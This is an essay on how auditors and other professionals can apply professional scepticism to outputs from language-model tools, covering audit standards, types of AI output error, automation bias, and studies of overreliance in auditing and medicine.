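# Professional scepticism in checking AI outputs

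## What professional scepticism means when the work comes from a machine

Professional scepticism means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. Auditing standards require it of anyone who checks a company's accounts. Auditors developed it for dealing with people, but they now have to apply it to software too, because audit teams have begun to use large language models for reading, summarising and drafting. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text from patterns in their training data.

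An auditor might give an AI tool a year of board minutes, some three hundred pages, and get back a clean two-page summary that covers a new warehouse, a refinancing and a change of finance director. Every statement in the summary is true, but it omits the directors' discussion in March of a former supplier who is suing the company for more than its annual profit. The summary reads just as well without it. The lawsuit is fictional, but the task is ordinary. The first worked example in the *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, is a tool that summarises board minutes.

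### What auditors mean by scepticism, and why they needed it

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its current standard, *AS 1000* (2024), defines professional scepticism as "an attitude that includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of audit evidence". The international standard, ISA 200, includes both elements and adds alertness to conditions that may indicate a misstatement due to error or fraud.

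Scepticism under AS 1000 also requires the auditor to weigh evidence that contradicts management's claims as well as evidence that supports them, and not to settle for evidence that is less than persuasive. She has to consider bias in management and in herself. She may not assume that management is either honest or dishonest. Auditors have long disputed whether this neutral start is strict enough, or whether she should presume some error from the outset.

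The need for scepticism is older than the accounting profession. The FRC's *Professional Scepticism* (2012) traces the British audit to the manorial households of the fourteenth century. Servants who held the lord's money or goods had to account for them to an auditor, who was the most trusted servant in the house, and they stayed answerable until he had heard and accepted the account. On the FRC's reading, the audit existed only because the lord could not take their fidelity for granted. Joint-stock companies adopted the arrangement in the nineteenth century, with shareholders in place of the lord and directors in place of the servants.

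Auditors usually check claims made by people with an interest in being believed. Directors, for example, prepare the accounts by which shareholders judge them. The IAASB, the international board that writes ISA 200, has recently tightened its rules on this. According to its staff's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), the revised fraud standard reminds auditors that management is often in the best position to commit fraud, and that they may need to corroborate management's answers from other sources. The board also deleted a phrase about the auditor's past experience of management's honesty, because it feared that even mentioning a good record would make auditors less probing. It wanted each audit to begin with a "fresh pair of eyes". Anyone who has used an AI tool for six months without trouble is in much the same position as an auditor with a long-standing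 client.

### What changes with a machine

A language model has no bonus that depends on the profit figure and no job to lose. That is partly good news, but it also takes away one of the auditor's best guides. When she checks a person's claim, she can ask who gains if it is false, and look hardest there. That question helps little with a model's mistakes, which the FRC attributes to the way models work: they depend on their training data, have a finite capacity, and can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. Such errors can affect items that nobody has any reason to hide. The lawsuit may have been left out of the summary simply because it filled half a page in three hundred.

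People with a stake in the outcome are still involved when a machine does the work. The minutes it summarises are still management's, and even a perfect summary of a misleading document is misleading. Whoever sold the tool has a stake too. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people respond to false answers from chatbots, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer also markets its system, and that the marketing can suppress the doubt the disclaimer should raise.

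A junior who has not understood a contract tends to leave signs of it, such as a vague sentence or a query in the margin. A language model's invented answers can be as fluent, confident and coherent as its correct ones, as Blanchard and colleagues note, so a reader can infer almost nothing about accuracy from the polish of the writing. The FRC's website has a small, harmless example of how a machine can obscure an error. It publishes the 2026 guidance as a PDF and as a web version produced by an AI tool, with a warning that no human has verified the conversion. In the PDF, one sentence breaks off after the words "risks to system" and starts again, which is plainly a drafting slip. The web version has a full stop after the fragment, which makes the slip easier to miss.

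No one can hold the machine responsible either. Adeel Ahmed, an audit manager, writes in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA that AI neither exercises professional scepticism nor takes responsibility for the conclusion. Responsibility stays with people, and when Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity, a tribunal rejected the argument. In practice, a reviewer who questions a director gets an answer that the director has to stand behind, but if she asks a model why it left out the lawsuit, she gets another output that also needs checking.

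The last difference, and the one reviewers most easily overlook, is that they often commissioned the work themselves. An auditor must be independent of the company she audits, but she is seldom independent of her own AI tool in a similar sense, since she wrote the prompt, chose the documents and has a deadline that the output helps her meet. In a recent trial, for example, the accounting firm KPMG set 100 AI agents (systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with some autonomy) to review a real company's financial statements alongside a human team, according to ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*. On the AI side, staff told the agents what to do, supplied data from earlier audits, checked the work and signed off the results.

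When the reviewer also writes the prompt, some of the errors will be her own. The FRC gives the example of a prompt that asks a tool to summarise a complex document, with no further instructions. The tool may shorten every part by a similar amount, although some parts matter far more to the audit than others. In another example, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and outdated facts in the memo skew what the tool treats as important. Reading the output sceptically does not help much here unless the reviewer is equally sceptical about her instructions.

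Standard-setters have so far kept the old definition of professional scepticism. In November 2026 the IAASB published the first of four guides on AI-enabled tools, and Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) stresses that the guide is non-authoritative and adds no new requirements. The board's staff had already said in 2025 that automated tools may help an auditor to be sceptical, for instance by picking out unusual trends in large data sets, but do not replace the need for scepticism.

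### Five ways for an output to be wrong

The FRC's guidance sorts the deficiencies of language-model outputs into five kinds. This is more useful to a reviewer than knowing only that AI makes mistakes, because it identifies what to look for. The table below applies the five kinds to the imaginary minutes.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Information that the model has made up | The summary reports a dividend that the board never discussed |
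| Omission | The absence of something that the output should contain | The summary has nothing about the lawsuit |
| Distortion | A false picture of the meaning, emphasis or implications of information | The directors were worried about a loan; the summary has them "reviewing" it |
| Faulty reasoning | An argument or conclusion without support or logic | One good quarter becomes proof that the company can pay its debts all year |
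| Inconsistency | A conflict within the output, or an unexplained conflict with earlier outputs | The loan is £4 million on page one and £40 million on page two |

Some of these errors are easier to see than others. A careful reader can catch the two loan figures without opening the minutes, and can probably catch the leap from one quarter to a year. The dividend and the softened worry look fine until somebody compares them with the source. An omission is hard to notice because it leaves no suspicious sentence to check. Ahmed makes this point about audit, where a missing clause or exception can matter as much as anything in the summary.

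The FRC explains the five kinds partly by claiming that language models have no true understanding of meaning, context or logic. People dispute that claim, but the classification does not depend on it, because a reviewer needs to find the missing lawsuit whatever the model understood.

A correct output can also do damage if auditors misuse it. The FRC treats misuse of output as a separate risk and gives the example of a tool that checks a batch of contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. Even if the tool does this perfectly, an auditor who mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts may skip work that would have found other obligations for which the company should set money aside. Or a team may treat the score from a risk-assessment tool as the conclusion, when the firm's method called for it only as an aid to judgement. Comparing the output with the source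 won't expose this kind of error, because the output is right, so the reviewer has to ask what the tool was for.

(The FRC names one further risk, that a firm's methodology itself permits uses of AI that fall short of auditing standards. That is a matter for the firm's technical staff more than for the person reading the summary.)

### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's output even when it is reliable. Both terms describe a person's tendency over many cases, while overreliance and underreliance describe what happens in a single case. A reviewer overrelies when she accepts an incorrect output and underrelies when she rejects a correct one.

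Professional usage is looser than this. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Artificial Intelligence and trust in the Chartered Accountancy profession* describes automation bias simply as human over-reliance on AI outputs, mainly to distinguish it from bias inside the system, such as a slant in the training data. But the tendency to over-rely is worth separating from over-reliance itself. A reviewer with a strong automation bias can go for months without over-relying on her tool if it happens to be right all that time. Her record will look excellent, but it won't show what she would do with a wrong output.

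Underreliance gets less attention from the profession, but it does harm too. In the KPMG trial, the firm's UK head of audit told the *Financial Times* that the AI went "deeper" than the human team and at times asked "better questions", as ITPro reports. An auditor who dismissed those questions because software had produced them would have done a worse audit. Accepting everything would also have been a mistake, because in the same trial a human accountant had to step in after an agent failed on a regulatory point. This is KPMG's own account of a test on one company, and the firm hopes to offer AI audits to clients. The trial shows that both errors are real risks, but not which is more common.

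### Doubting, verifying, relying

Blanchard and colleagues define three steps in how a reviewer handles an output. Scepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need verification. Verification is checking it against one or more other sources. Reliance is whether the response affects the decision. Their definition of scepticism is narrower than the auditor's, which also includes weighing evidence, so "doubt" is a better word for the first step.

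The steps do not always occur together. The auditor may suspect that two pages cannot cover a whole year and use them anyway because it is late. She may reject the summary on a hunch, without finding anything wrong with it. Or she may check the summary and miss the error. If she traces each item back to the minutes, she will confirm the warehouse, the refinancing and the new finance director, but she will still not know about the lawsuit the summary left out. For this reason, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempting verification from successfully detecting the error.

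They also describe two ways doubt can begin. A reader may notice something implausible or inconsistent in the response, or may know that its type of content (citations, numerical claims, medical guidance) is prone to error or carries high stakes. The smooth summary contains nothing that looks wrong, so an auditor will doubt it only if she already knows that summaries leave things out. It is uncertain how well that knowledge works in practice, because none of the studies in the review compared a riskier type of content with a safer one.

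The FRC's 2012 paper, written by the APB, a body within the FRC, describes a similar sequence in which steps can repeat. Doubt and trust are states of mind that come in degrees. While both are weak, a person may suspend judgement indefinitely or start an inquiry, whose results shift the state of mind and can lead to further inquiry. Acceptance or rejection follows only when trust or doubt has grown strong enough. The paper describes how an auditor ought to reach a judgement. Whether people behave that way when using a chatbot is an empirical question.

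Some evidence suggests that people can become more sceptical of AI without relying on it less. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a warning that discredited AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce how much specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them. Most of the studies in the review could not have detected this difference, because nearly all of them measured reliance and few measured doubt or verification directly. The participants in this literature are also mostly consumers, students and other people trying to get a task done, and an auditor whose job is to doubt may behave differently. Still, the gap in measurement affects how to interpret almost any result in the field. If people accept fewer wrong answers after an intervention, they may have got better at checking,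 or they may just have started to distrust all answers, including the right ones.

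## What separates a sceptical reviewer from an enthusiast

An enthusiast expects an output to be right and accepts it unless something looks wrong. She need not be lazy or gullible. Given the two-page summary of the board minutes, she may read every line, see that the figures agree and the dates run in order, and file it. A sceptic who reads it with the same care may still want some evidence that the summary is right before she files it. Looking for that evidence leads her to the missing lawsuit, which the enthusiast overlooks.

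### How much to suspect at the outset

Sceptics disagree about what to assume at the start. Neutral scepticism means not assuming a claim is right or wrong before seeing the evidence. Presumptive doubt means assuming there is some error and requiring more evidence to accept a claim than to reject it. Forensic accountants, who investigate suspected fraud, generally use presumptive doubt. They assume management is dishonest to some degree unless the evidence suggests otherwise.

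Auditing has drifted towards the forensic view. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Can you doubt and distrust and still do your job?*, auditors openly trusted management until the late 1930s. They then adopted "trust but verify", though they were not yet expected to hunt for fraud. More recently, they have moved towards presuming a degree of dishonesty. Quadackers's doctoral dissertation, *A Study of Auditors’ Skeptical Characteristics* (2009), adds that an American review panel urged auditors to borrow the forensic view in 2000, and that the international fraud standard lost its explicit statement of neutrality in 2005, though the American standard still has one.

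The accounting researcher Mark Nelson proposed a definition in 2009 that leans towards doubt. He considers an auditor sceptical to the extent that her judgements and decisions reflect a heightened assessment of the risk that a claim is wrong, given the information she has. He adds that a more sceptical auditor needs more persuasive evidence before she concludes that a claim is right. Quadackers objects that the main definition describes how sceptics behave without saying what scepticism is. He thinks the remark about needing more evidence comes closer. The objection has some practical force, because a reviewer who marks down every AI output because she dislikes the vendor would satisfy Nelson's main definition without weighing any evidence.

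Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, tested whether neutrality or presumptive doubt better describes what auditors do. They gave 96 auditors at a large firm in the Netherlands, from seniors to partners, a case in which the client's control environment posed either a higher or a lower risk. They measured neutrality with one questionnaire and presumptive doubt with another, which asks how far a person trusts other people. Low trust predicted sceptical judgements and decisions better than neutrality did, particularly when the risk was higher. The researchers concluded that presumptive doubt was an appropriate stance for auditors.

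That result has not held up well elsewhere. Hesarzadeh, Bagherpour Valashani and Rajabalizadeh, in *An Investigation of the Relationship between Two Dimensions of Professional Skepticism*, gave 97 auditors scenarios taken mainly from the Dutch study. In the high-risk case they found the reverse, with neutrality the stronger predictor. Even if the two studies had agreed, they would have shown only which auditors make sceptical judgements, and a sceptical judgement can be mistaken. The measures in Quadackers's dissertation, for example, include how likely the auditor thinks fraud is and how many hours of work she budgets. A distrustful person will tend to score high on both whether or not anything is wrong.

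A reviewer checking a claim written by a language model has little reason to presume dishonesty, but can have very good reason to presume error. Presuming error is also easier to do well with a model than with a person, because a firm can run the tool on many documents whose contents it already knows and count the mistakes, which it could not do with a finance director.

### What the starting point does to the evidence

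Suppose a reviewer believes that 5% of a tool's outputs are wrong, and she has a check that passes 95% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, she expects the check to pass 9,025 of the 9,500 right ones and 150 of the 500 wrong ones. If an output passes, the chance that it is wrong is 150 out of 9,175, or 1.6%.

A colleague who believes that 30% of the outputs are wrong runs the same check and gets the same pass. Out of 10,000 outputs, she expects 3,000 wrong ones, of which 900 will pass, and 7,000 right ones, of which 6,650 will pass. She therefore puts the chance that the output is wrong at 900 out of 7,550, or 11.9%. A second pass lowers her estimate to 4.1% and a third to 1.3%. She needs three passes to get below the level the more trusting reviewer reached with one, although both reason correctly from the evidence.

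Those passes must be independent of one another. A reviewer who reads the summary three times will probably miss the same errors each time, so her readings don't count as three checks. Some checks also cannot detect certain errors. Tracing each item back to the minutes cannot reveal the missing lawsuit, so a pass on that check should not reassure the auditor about omissions at all.

A reviewer's initial estimate of the chance of error matters even more when a check fails. This check fails 5% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones, so a failure should raise one reviewer's estimate from 5% to 42% and her colleague's from 30% to 86%. An extreme enthusiast who began at one in a thousand would put it at only 1.4% after a failure, and would logically conclude that the check was probably wrong. The problem is her initial estimate, which is so low that one failed check hardly changes it.

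Neutral scepticism is hard to put into numbers. Assuming a 50% chance of error would be far too suspicious of a tool that errs once in twenty outputs. The nearest equivalent to neutrality is probably to start from the tool's measured error rate on the same kind of task, if anyone has measured it. Presumptive doubt can then mean starting above that rate or demanding more evidence before accepting an output. A reviewer who accepts an output only when the chance of error is below 1% needs two checking passes if she starts at 5% and four if she starts at 30%.

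### Traits, mindsets and attitudes

If scepticism were a fixed part of a person's character, a firm could simply hire sceptics to check its AI outputs. In 2010 the accounting researcher Kathy Hurtt published a 30-item questionnaire that treats scepticism somewhat like this, as a set of six traits: a questioning mind, suspension of judgement, a search for knowledge, interpersonal understanding, self-esteem and autonomy. Quadackers and colleagues used this questionnaire to measure neutrality.

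Most of the traits are also useful for checking a machine's output. A questioning mind and a search for knowledge help as much with an AI summary as with a director. Suspension of judgement may help more, because the tool produces something that looks finished within seconds and the reviewer has to resist accepting it straight away. Autonomy, the habit of making up one's own mind instead of taking another's word, applies to any source. Self-esteem is useful for a slightly different reason. In an audit, it helps a junior press a finance director for an answer. A chatbot won't intimidate her, but she still needs some confidence in her own reading to overrule fluent prose. Interpersonal understanding, a grasp of why people might mislead, is the least applicable to a machine, though it still helps with the people around the tool, such as the managers who wrote the minutes.

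The questionnaire has had mixed results. *Exploratory Factor Analysis on Hurtt's Professional Skepticism Scale* (2013) tested it in Malaysia and found that only five of the six traits held up. Suspension of judgement dropped out, apparently because respondents thought it would delay work with a deadline. This may reflect Malaysian audit deadlines more than scepticism, but AI tools also tend to arrive together with tighter deadlines. Olsen, Brevik and colleagues (2015), in *What Personality Traits Make Auditors Professionally Skeptical?*, gave the questionnaire to 83 Norwegian accounting students together with a general personality test. A questioning mind went with frankness, a readiness to express anger and a sense of competence, not with low trust as they had expected.

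Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory*, make the more basic complaint that the items are too general to predict what an auditor will do on a particular job. Someone can agree that "learning is exciting" and still accept a weak estimate without challenging it. Nolder and Kadous would rather treat scepticism as a mindset together with an attitude, both of which depend on the situation.

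A mindset, in their sense, is a way of processing information that suits a task, including how open the auditor is to new evidence and whether she looks for facts that would contradict the claim. An attitude is her evaluation of something specific, such as this year's estimate of bad debts, and it includes feelings as well as beliefs. She can stop inquiring because she feels comfortable with a figure, or keep going because she dreads having too little evidence. Mindset and attitude affect each other, since processing information carefully gives her a better idea of the risk, and a sense of risk makes her process it more carefully. Mindsets tend to persist from one task to the next, but a prompt or a change of task can replace them fairly easily.

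On this view, "enthusiast" describes how someone is treating an output, so the same auditor might be an enthusiast about the tool's summaries and a sceptic about its calculations. Nolder and Kadous offer a theory and ways to measure it, not an experiment, but a finding by Quadackers fits the theory. Among 291 Dutch auditors, partners trusted other people more than their juniors did, yet made the most sceptical judgements. Experience or responsibility had apparently made up for their less sceptical dispositions.

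### Telling doubt from skill

A reviewer can challenge many outputs and still be bad at spotting wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two abilities. Imagine that every output strikes the reviewer as suspicious to some degree, and that wrong outputs strike her as more suspicious on average, with a good deal of overlap. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Her doubt threshold, written c, is how suspicious an output must look before she challenges it, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If both kinds of output follow bell curves with the same spread, then

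caught errors = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Caught errors are the share of wrong outputs that she challenges, and false alarms are the share of right ones. The table shows what happens to a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5 as she moves her threshold. The last column assumes a batch of 100 outputs, ten of them wrong.

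| Doubt threshold | Caught errors | False alarms | In a batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (c = 1) | 40% | 4% | 4 errors caught, 4 right outputs challenged |
| Middle (c = 0) | 77% | 23% | 8 errors caught, 20 right outputs challenged |
| Low (c = −1) | 96% | 60% | 10 errors caught, 54 right outputs challenged |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. An enthusiast is near the top of the table and a heavy doubter near the bottom, so counting only the errors caught would make the doubter seem far better at the job. The reviewer would really improve by raising her sensitivity to 2.5 while keeping the middle threshold. She would then catch 89% of the errors and challenge only 11% of the correct outputs.

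An auditor's sensitivity depends on what she looks at as well as on her talent. If she reads only the summary, she has almost no sensitivity to the missing lawsuit, and to do better she has to read the minutes. When d′ is zero, the two formulas give the same number, so lowering her threshold only makes her reject good and bad summaries at the same higher rate.

Few researchers have measured both quantities in people using a chatbot. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2024), in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, measured them in 196 American students taking a hard multiple-choice quiz of 30 questions. Some students had no help. The others had a simulated chatbot that gave hallucinated answers to nine of the questions, such as crediting Hearst Castle to an invented Italian immigrant. The chatbot used a neutral tone with 68 students and added polite phrases such as "with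 respect" for the other 52. All the students found out immediately after each question whether their answer was right.

Pak and colleagues count agreement with a right answer as a hit and agreement with a hallucination as a false alarm, so their false alarm is a missed error in the formulas above. They report false alarm rates of 25% with the neutral chatbot and 20% with the polite one. Politeness raised sensitivity from 0.79 to 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and caution from 0.10 to 0.20, on a scale from −1 to +1. The students' ratings of their trust in the chatbot did not differ significantly, but those with the polite version found the quiz more mentally demanding. The researchers suspect that these students paid closer attention, perhaps only because a polite chatbot was new to them.

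The students may have been easier to fool than those percentages suggest. If the neutral group had accepted 64% of the 21 right answers, the hit rate in the paper, and 25% of the nine hallucinations, it could have scored at most 67%, even if it found the correct option every time it rejected a hallucination. It scored 68%. The figures are much more consistent if the percentages are shares of all 30 questions. The neutral group would then have accepted about 83% of the hallucinations and the polite group about 67%, giving a d′ of roughly 0.4 and 0.8 and doubt thresholds of about 1.2 and 0.8, respectively. Politeness would have helped more than the paper reports, but both groups would have been poor at telling hallucinations from facts.

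### The enthusiast's best case

One result from the same quiz is awkward for sceptics. Students without a chatbot scored 39%. A student who accepted every chatbot answer, including the hallucinations, would have scored 70%, slightly above the average for either group that combined the chatbot with their own judgement.

The table of thresholds supports the same conclusion. If ten outputs in a hundred are wrong, a reviewer who accepts them all makes ten mistakes. A reviewer who uses the middle threshold makes 22, because she misses two errors and challenges 20 correct outputs. Each of those 20 challenges interrupts sound work, and somebody has to deal with it. Sceptics can fairly reply that the mistakes are not equally serious, since a needless challenge may take ten minutes of checking the meeting minutes, while a missed lawsuit may ruin the audit. But that reply depends on the stakes and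 on the effort of checking, so it doesn't support doubting every output equally.

The enthusiast can also argue that a machine's good record should count for more than a person's. Auditors have reason to distrust a director's record, because a director can keep honest books for nine years in order to be believed in the tenth. An ordinary summarising tool is unlikely to do anything similar. If it has summarised two hundred sets of minutes well, its summary of the next set, from a similar company, is probably fine too, and a reviewer who ignores this discards good evidence. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people did this, turning against an algorithm after they saw it err, even where it outperformed humans overall.

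A tool's good record is a strong argument for relying on it, but only if somebody has checked that record. Most enthusiasts have only months of outputs in which they noticed nothing wrong. Even a checked record can mislead, because a tool with a true error rate of 3% has about a one in twenty chance of producing 100 outputs without a mistake, so a clean run of 100 cannot rule out that rate. The record also applies only to the version of the tool and the kind of document that were checked, and a supplier can change the version overnight.

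### When enthusiasts and sceptics check the same suggestions

The most direct evidence on how attitudes affect checking comes from an experiment by Beck and colleagues with 2,784 online platform workers in the United States. The task was similar to audit work. Participants each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it, and they had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could decide which ones were wrong and how.

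A week earlier, 1,230 of these people had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. The half who were less favourable to AI changed more of its suggestions than the favourable half. They missed fewer wrong suggestions, rejected more right ones and were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance more strongly than age, sex or ethnicity, and the link between favourable attitudes and missed errors remained after the researchers controlled for these and for time spent. The people who had not taken the survey performed much like the enthusiasts. If they are typical, a firm that recruits reviewers without asking what they think of AI will mostly get enthusiasts.

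The researchers take this to mean that sceptics detect errors more reliably. That may be true, but a group that catches more errors and also raises more false alarms may simply have a lower threshold for doubt, as in the lower rows of the table. The design also rewarded a low threshold, because Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, and four of those seven suggestions were wrong. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%, not far below the participants' averages of 66% to 68%. With a tool that errs once in twenty outputs, the same sceptics might well have scored lower than the enthusiasts. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so people who are wary of AI may differ in some other way that makes them better at reading tables.

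Accuracy varied by far more than two points depending on the kind of error. People caught 82% of the suggestions in which the figure was garbled, for instance by confusing two digits, and about 77% of those that gave a figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though every screen showed a summary of those rules. In one further table the suggestion was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways to measure emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it. A sceptical attitude does little to help reviewers who lack the knowledge to tell which suggestions to doubt.

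Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to different conditions, most of which made little difference. Some people saw three correct suggestions first and others three incorrect ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven. Apparently three examples are too few to turn an enthusiast into a sceptic, or the other way round. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help either, though it was only 75 pence. People who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one as wrong rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, so they missed more errors but also spoiled fewer correct figures.

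### Doubting the wrong source

Distrust of AI can make an auditor less sceptical of her client. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors recruited through major firms in the Netherlands. The auditors had to judge a discount rate, the figure that converts future income into a value today. Management had proposed an aggressive rate, and a valuation specialist told the auditors so. The specialist's reliance on AI varied, while the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same for everyone.

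Just before the case, the researchers asked some auditors to write about their weakest professional skills and others to write about their strongest. Many of these auditors ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest. Those who had written about weaknesses were more likely to discount the advice when it relied heavily on AI, and they rated the specialist as less competent. As a result, they were more willing to accept management's aggressive figure. Those who had written about their strengths did not discount the advice for relying on AI.

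These auditors were very sceptical, but of the one source that was warning them about the client. An auditor who sets aside a specialist's advice still needs a discount rate, and management's was available. Peecher and colleagues interpret the reaction as self-protection. They suggest that as firms praise digital skills, experienced auditors feel their own expertise is losing value and respond by giving less credit to work that relies on the new skills.

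In the second experiment, another group wrote about their commute to work as a neutral comparison. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did. Moone (2026), in *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, reports that the researchers collected the answers on paper and in person to prevent distractions, and that they called the results robust. The experiments support a central point in Nolder and Kadous, because a few minutes of writing changed how experienced professionals weighed the same evidence.

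Peecher and colleagues recommend the writing exercise to audit firms as a first step. But the specialist in these experiments was always right, so giving the advice more weight was always an improvement. Experiments that plant wrong advice have the opposite bias, because any extra trust in that advice does harm. Auditors who feel secure in their own skills may be better at judging AI-supported advice, or they may just accept more of it. To find out which, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a specialist whose AI got the discount rate wrong.

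## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Researchers who study how people treat bad advice from a machine usually have to plant the advice themselves. They then look for two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes for clinicians. A commission error is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error is failing to act because the machine did not prompt it.

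The auditor with the board minutes can make both. If the summary reports a dividend that the board never discussed and she copies it into her file, she has made a commission error. If she never asks about the lawsuit because the summary doesn't mention it, she has made an omission error. (The terms are confusingly close. An omission is a gap in the output, while an omission error is the reviewer's failure to notice what is missing.)

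### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known figures, which come from an earlier experiment with a simulated AI system. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

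| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps are very large, but they combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how well they would have done alone. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly without help, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are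 susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a more recent study of a working tool, provides the missing baseline. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases chosen for their difficulty. In 140 consultations, a copilot built on the language model GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses while the doctor talked. In the other 120, it still produced suggestions but did not show them to the doctor.

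Hiding the copilot's suggestions shows how often doctors make the same mistakes on their own. When the copilot was wrong and its suggestion was hidden, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). When the wrong suggestion was visible, it matched in 29 of 51 (57%). Without the hidden condition, researchers might have counted all 29 matches as overreliance, although about 21 would have been expected even if the doctors hadn't seen the suggestion. After adjustment, the difference between the conditions was 17 percentage points and not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), so the study is compatible with a large effect or with none.

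The copilot also helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it, after adjustment, even though its main suggestion was wrong in more than a third of the cases. However, the doctors without it had no other reference to consult, so the comparison favours the tool, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

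The clearest randomised evidence on language-model advice is a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. The researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

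Three graders, who did not know which doctors had received the errors, scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. These averages include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the errors elsewhere did not lower reasoning scores in those three cases, they lowered them by an average of about 28 points in the cases that contained errors.

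The trial compares flawed advice with perfect advice, so part of the 14 points may reflect help the second group didn't get. But wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline. Such errors also reach patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a machine's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

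### Missing what the machine missed

Omission errors are harder to study, because an experiment that gives people a suggestion every time never tests what they do without one. Sánchez describes an experiment that did test this. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms, once with AI prompts marking suspicious areas and once without. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone but only 39% with the AI.

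This fall is a cleaner measure of harm than the figures from Dratsch and colleagues because the same people read the same images both ways. The readers had shown they could find many of these cancers. But the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than a reader would normally meet.

### When attention drifts

One explanation for both errors is that people stop looking carefully when a machine is usually right. *Black Box Warning* quotes an argument about aviation by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to use all the information they have. If this explains the errors, we would expect reviewers to open fewer source documents and spend less time on each, and to do so more as the run of correct outputs gets longer. We would also expect them to catch the errors once something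 makes them look carefully.

The breast-screening study tracked the readers' eyes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press account, readers looked less often and for less time at cases where the AI had missed a cancer. This fits a general decline in attention, but such a decline should also have reduced their looking on the other images, and Sánchez reports that their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. The prompts may instead have drawn their eyes to whatever the AI had flagged, leaving less attention for other areas. With only ten readers, though, a small general decline could have gone unnoticed.

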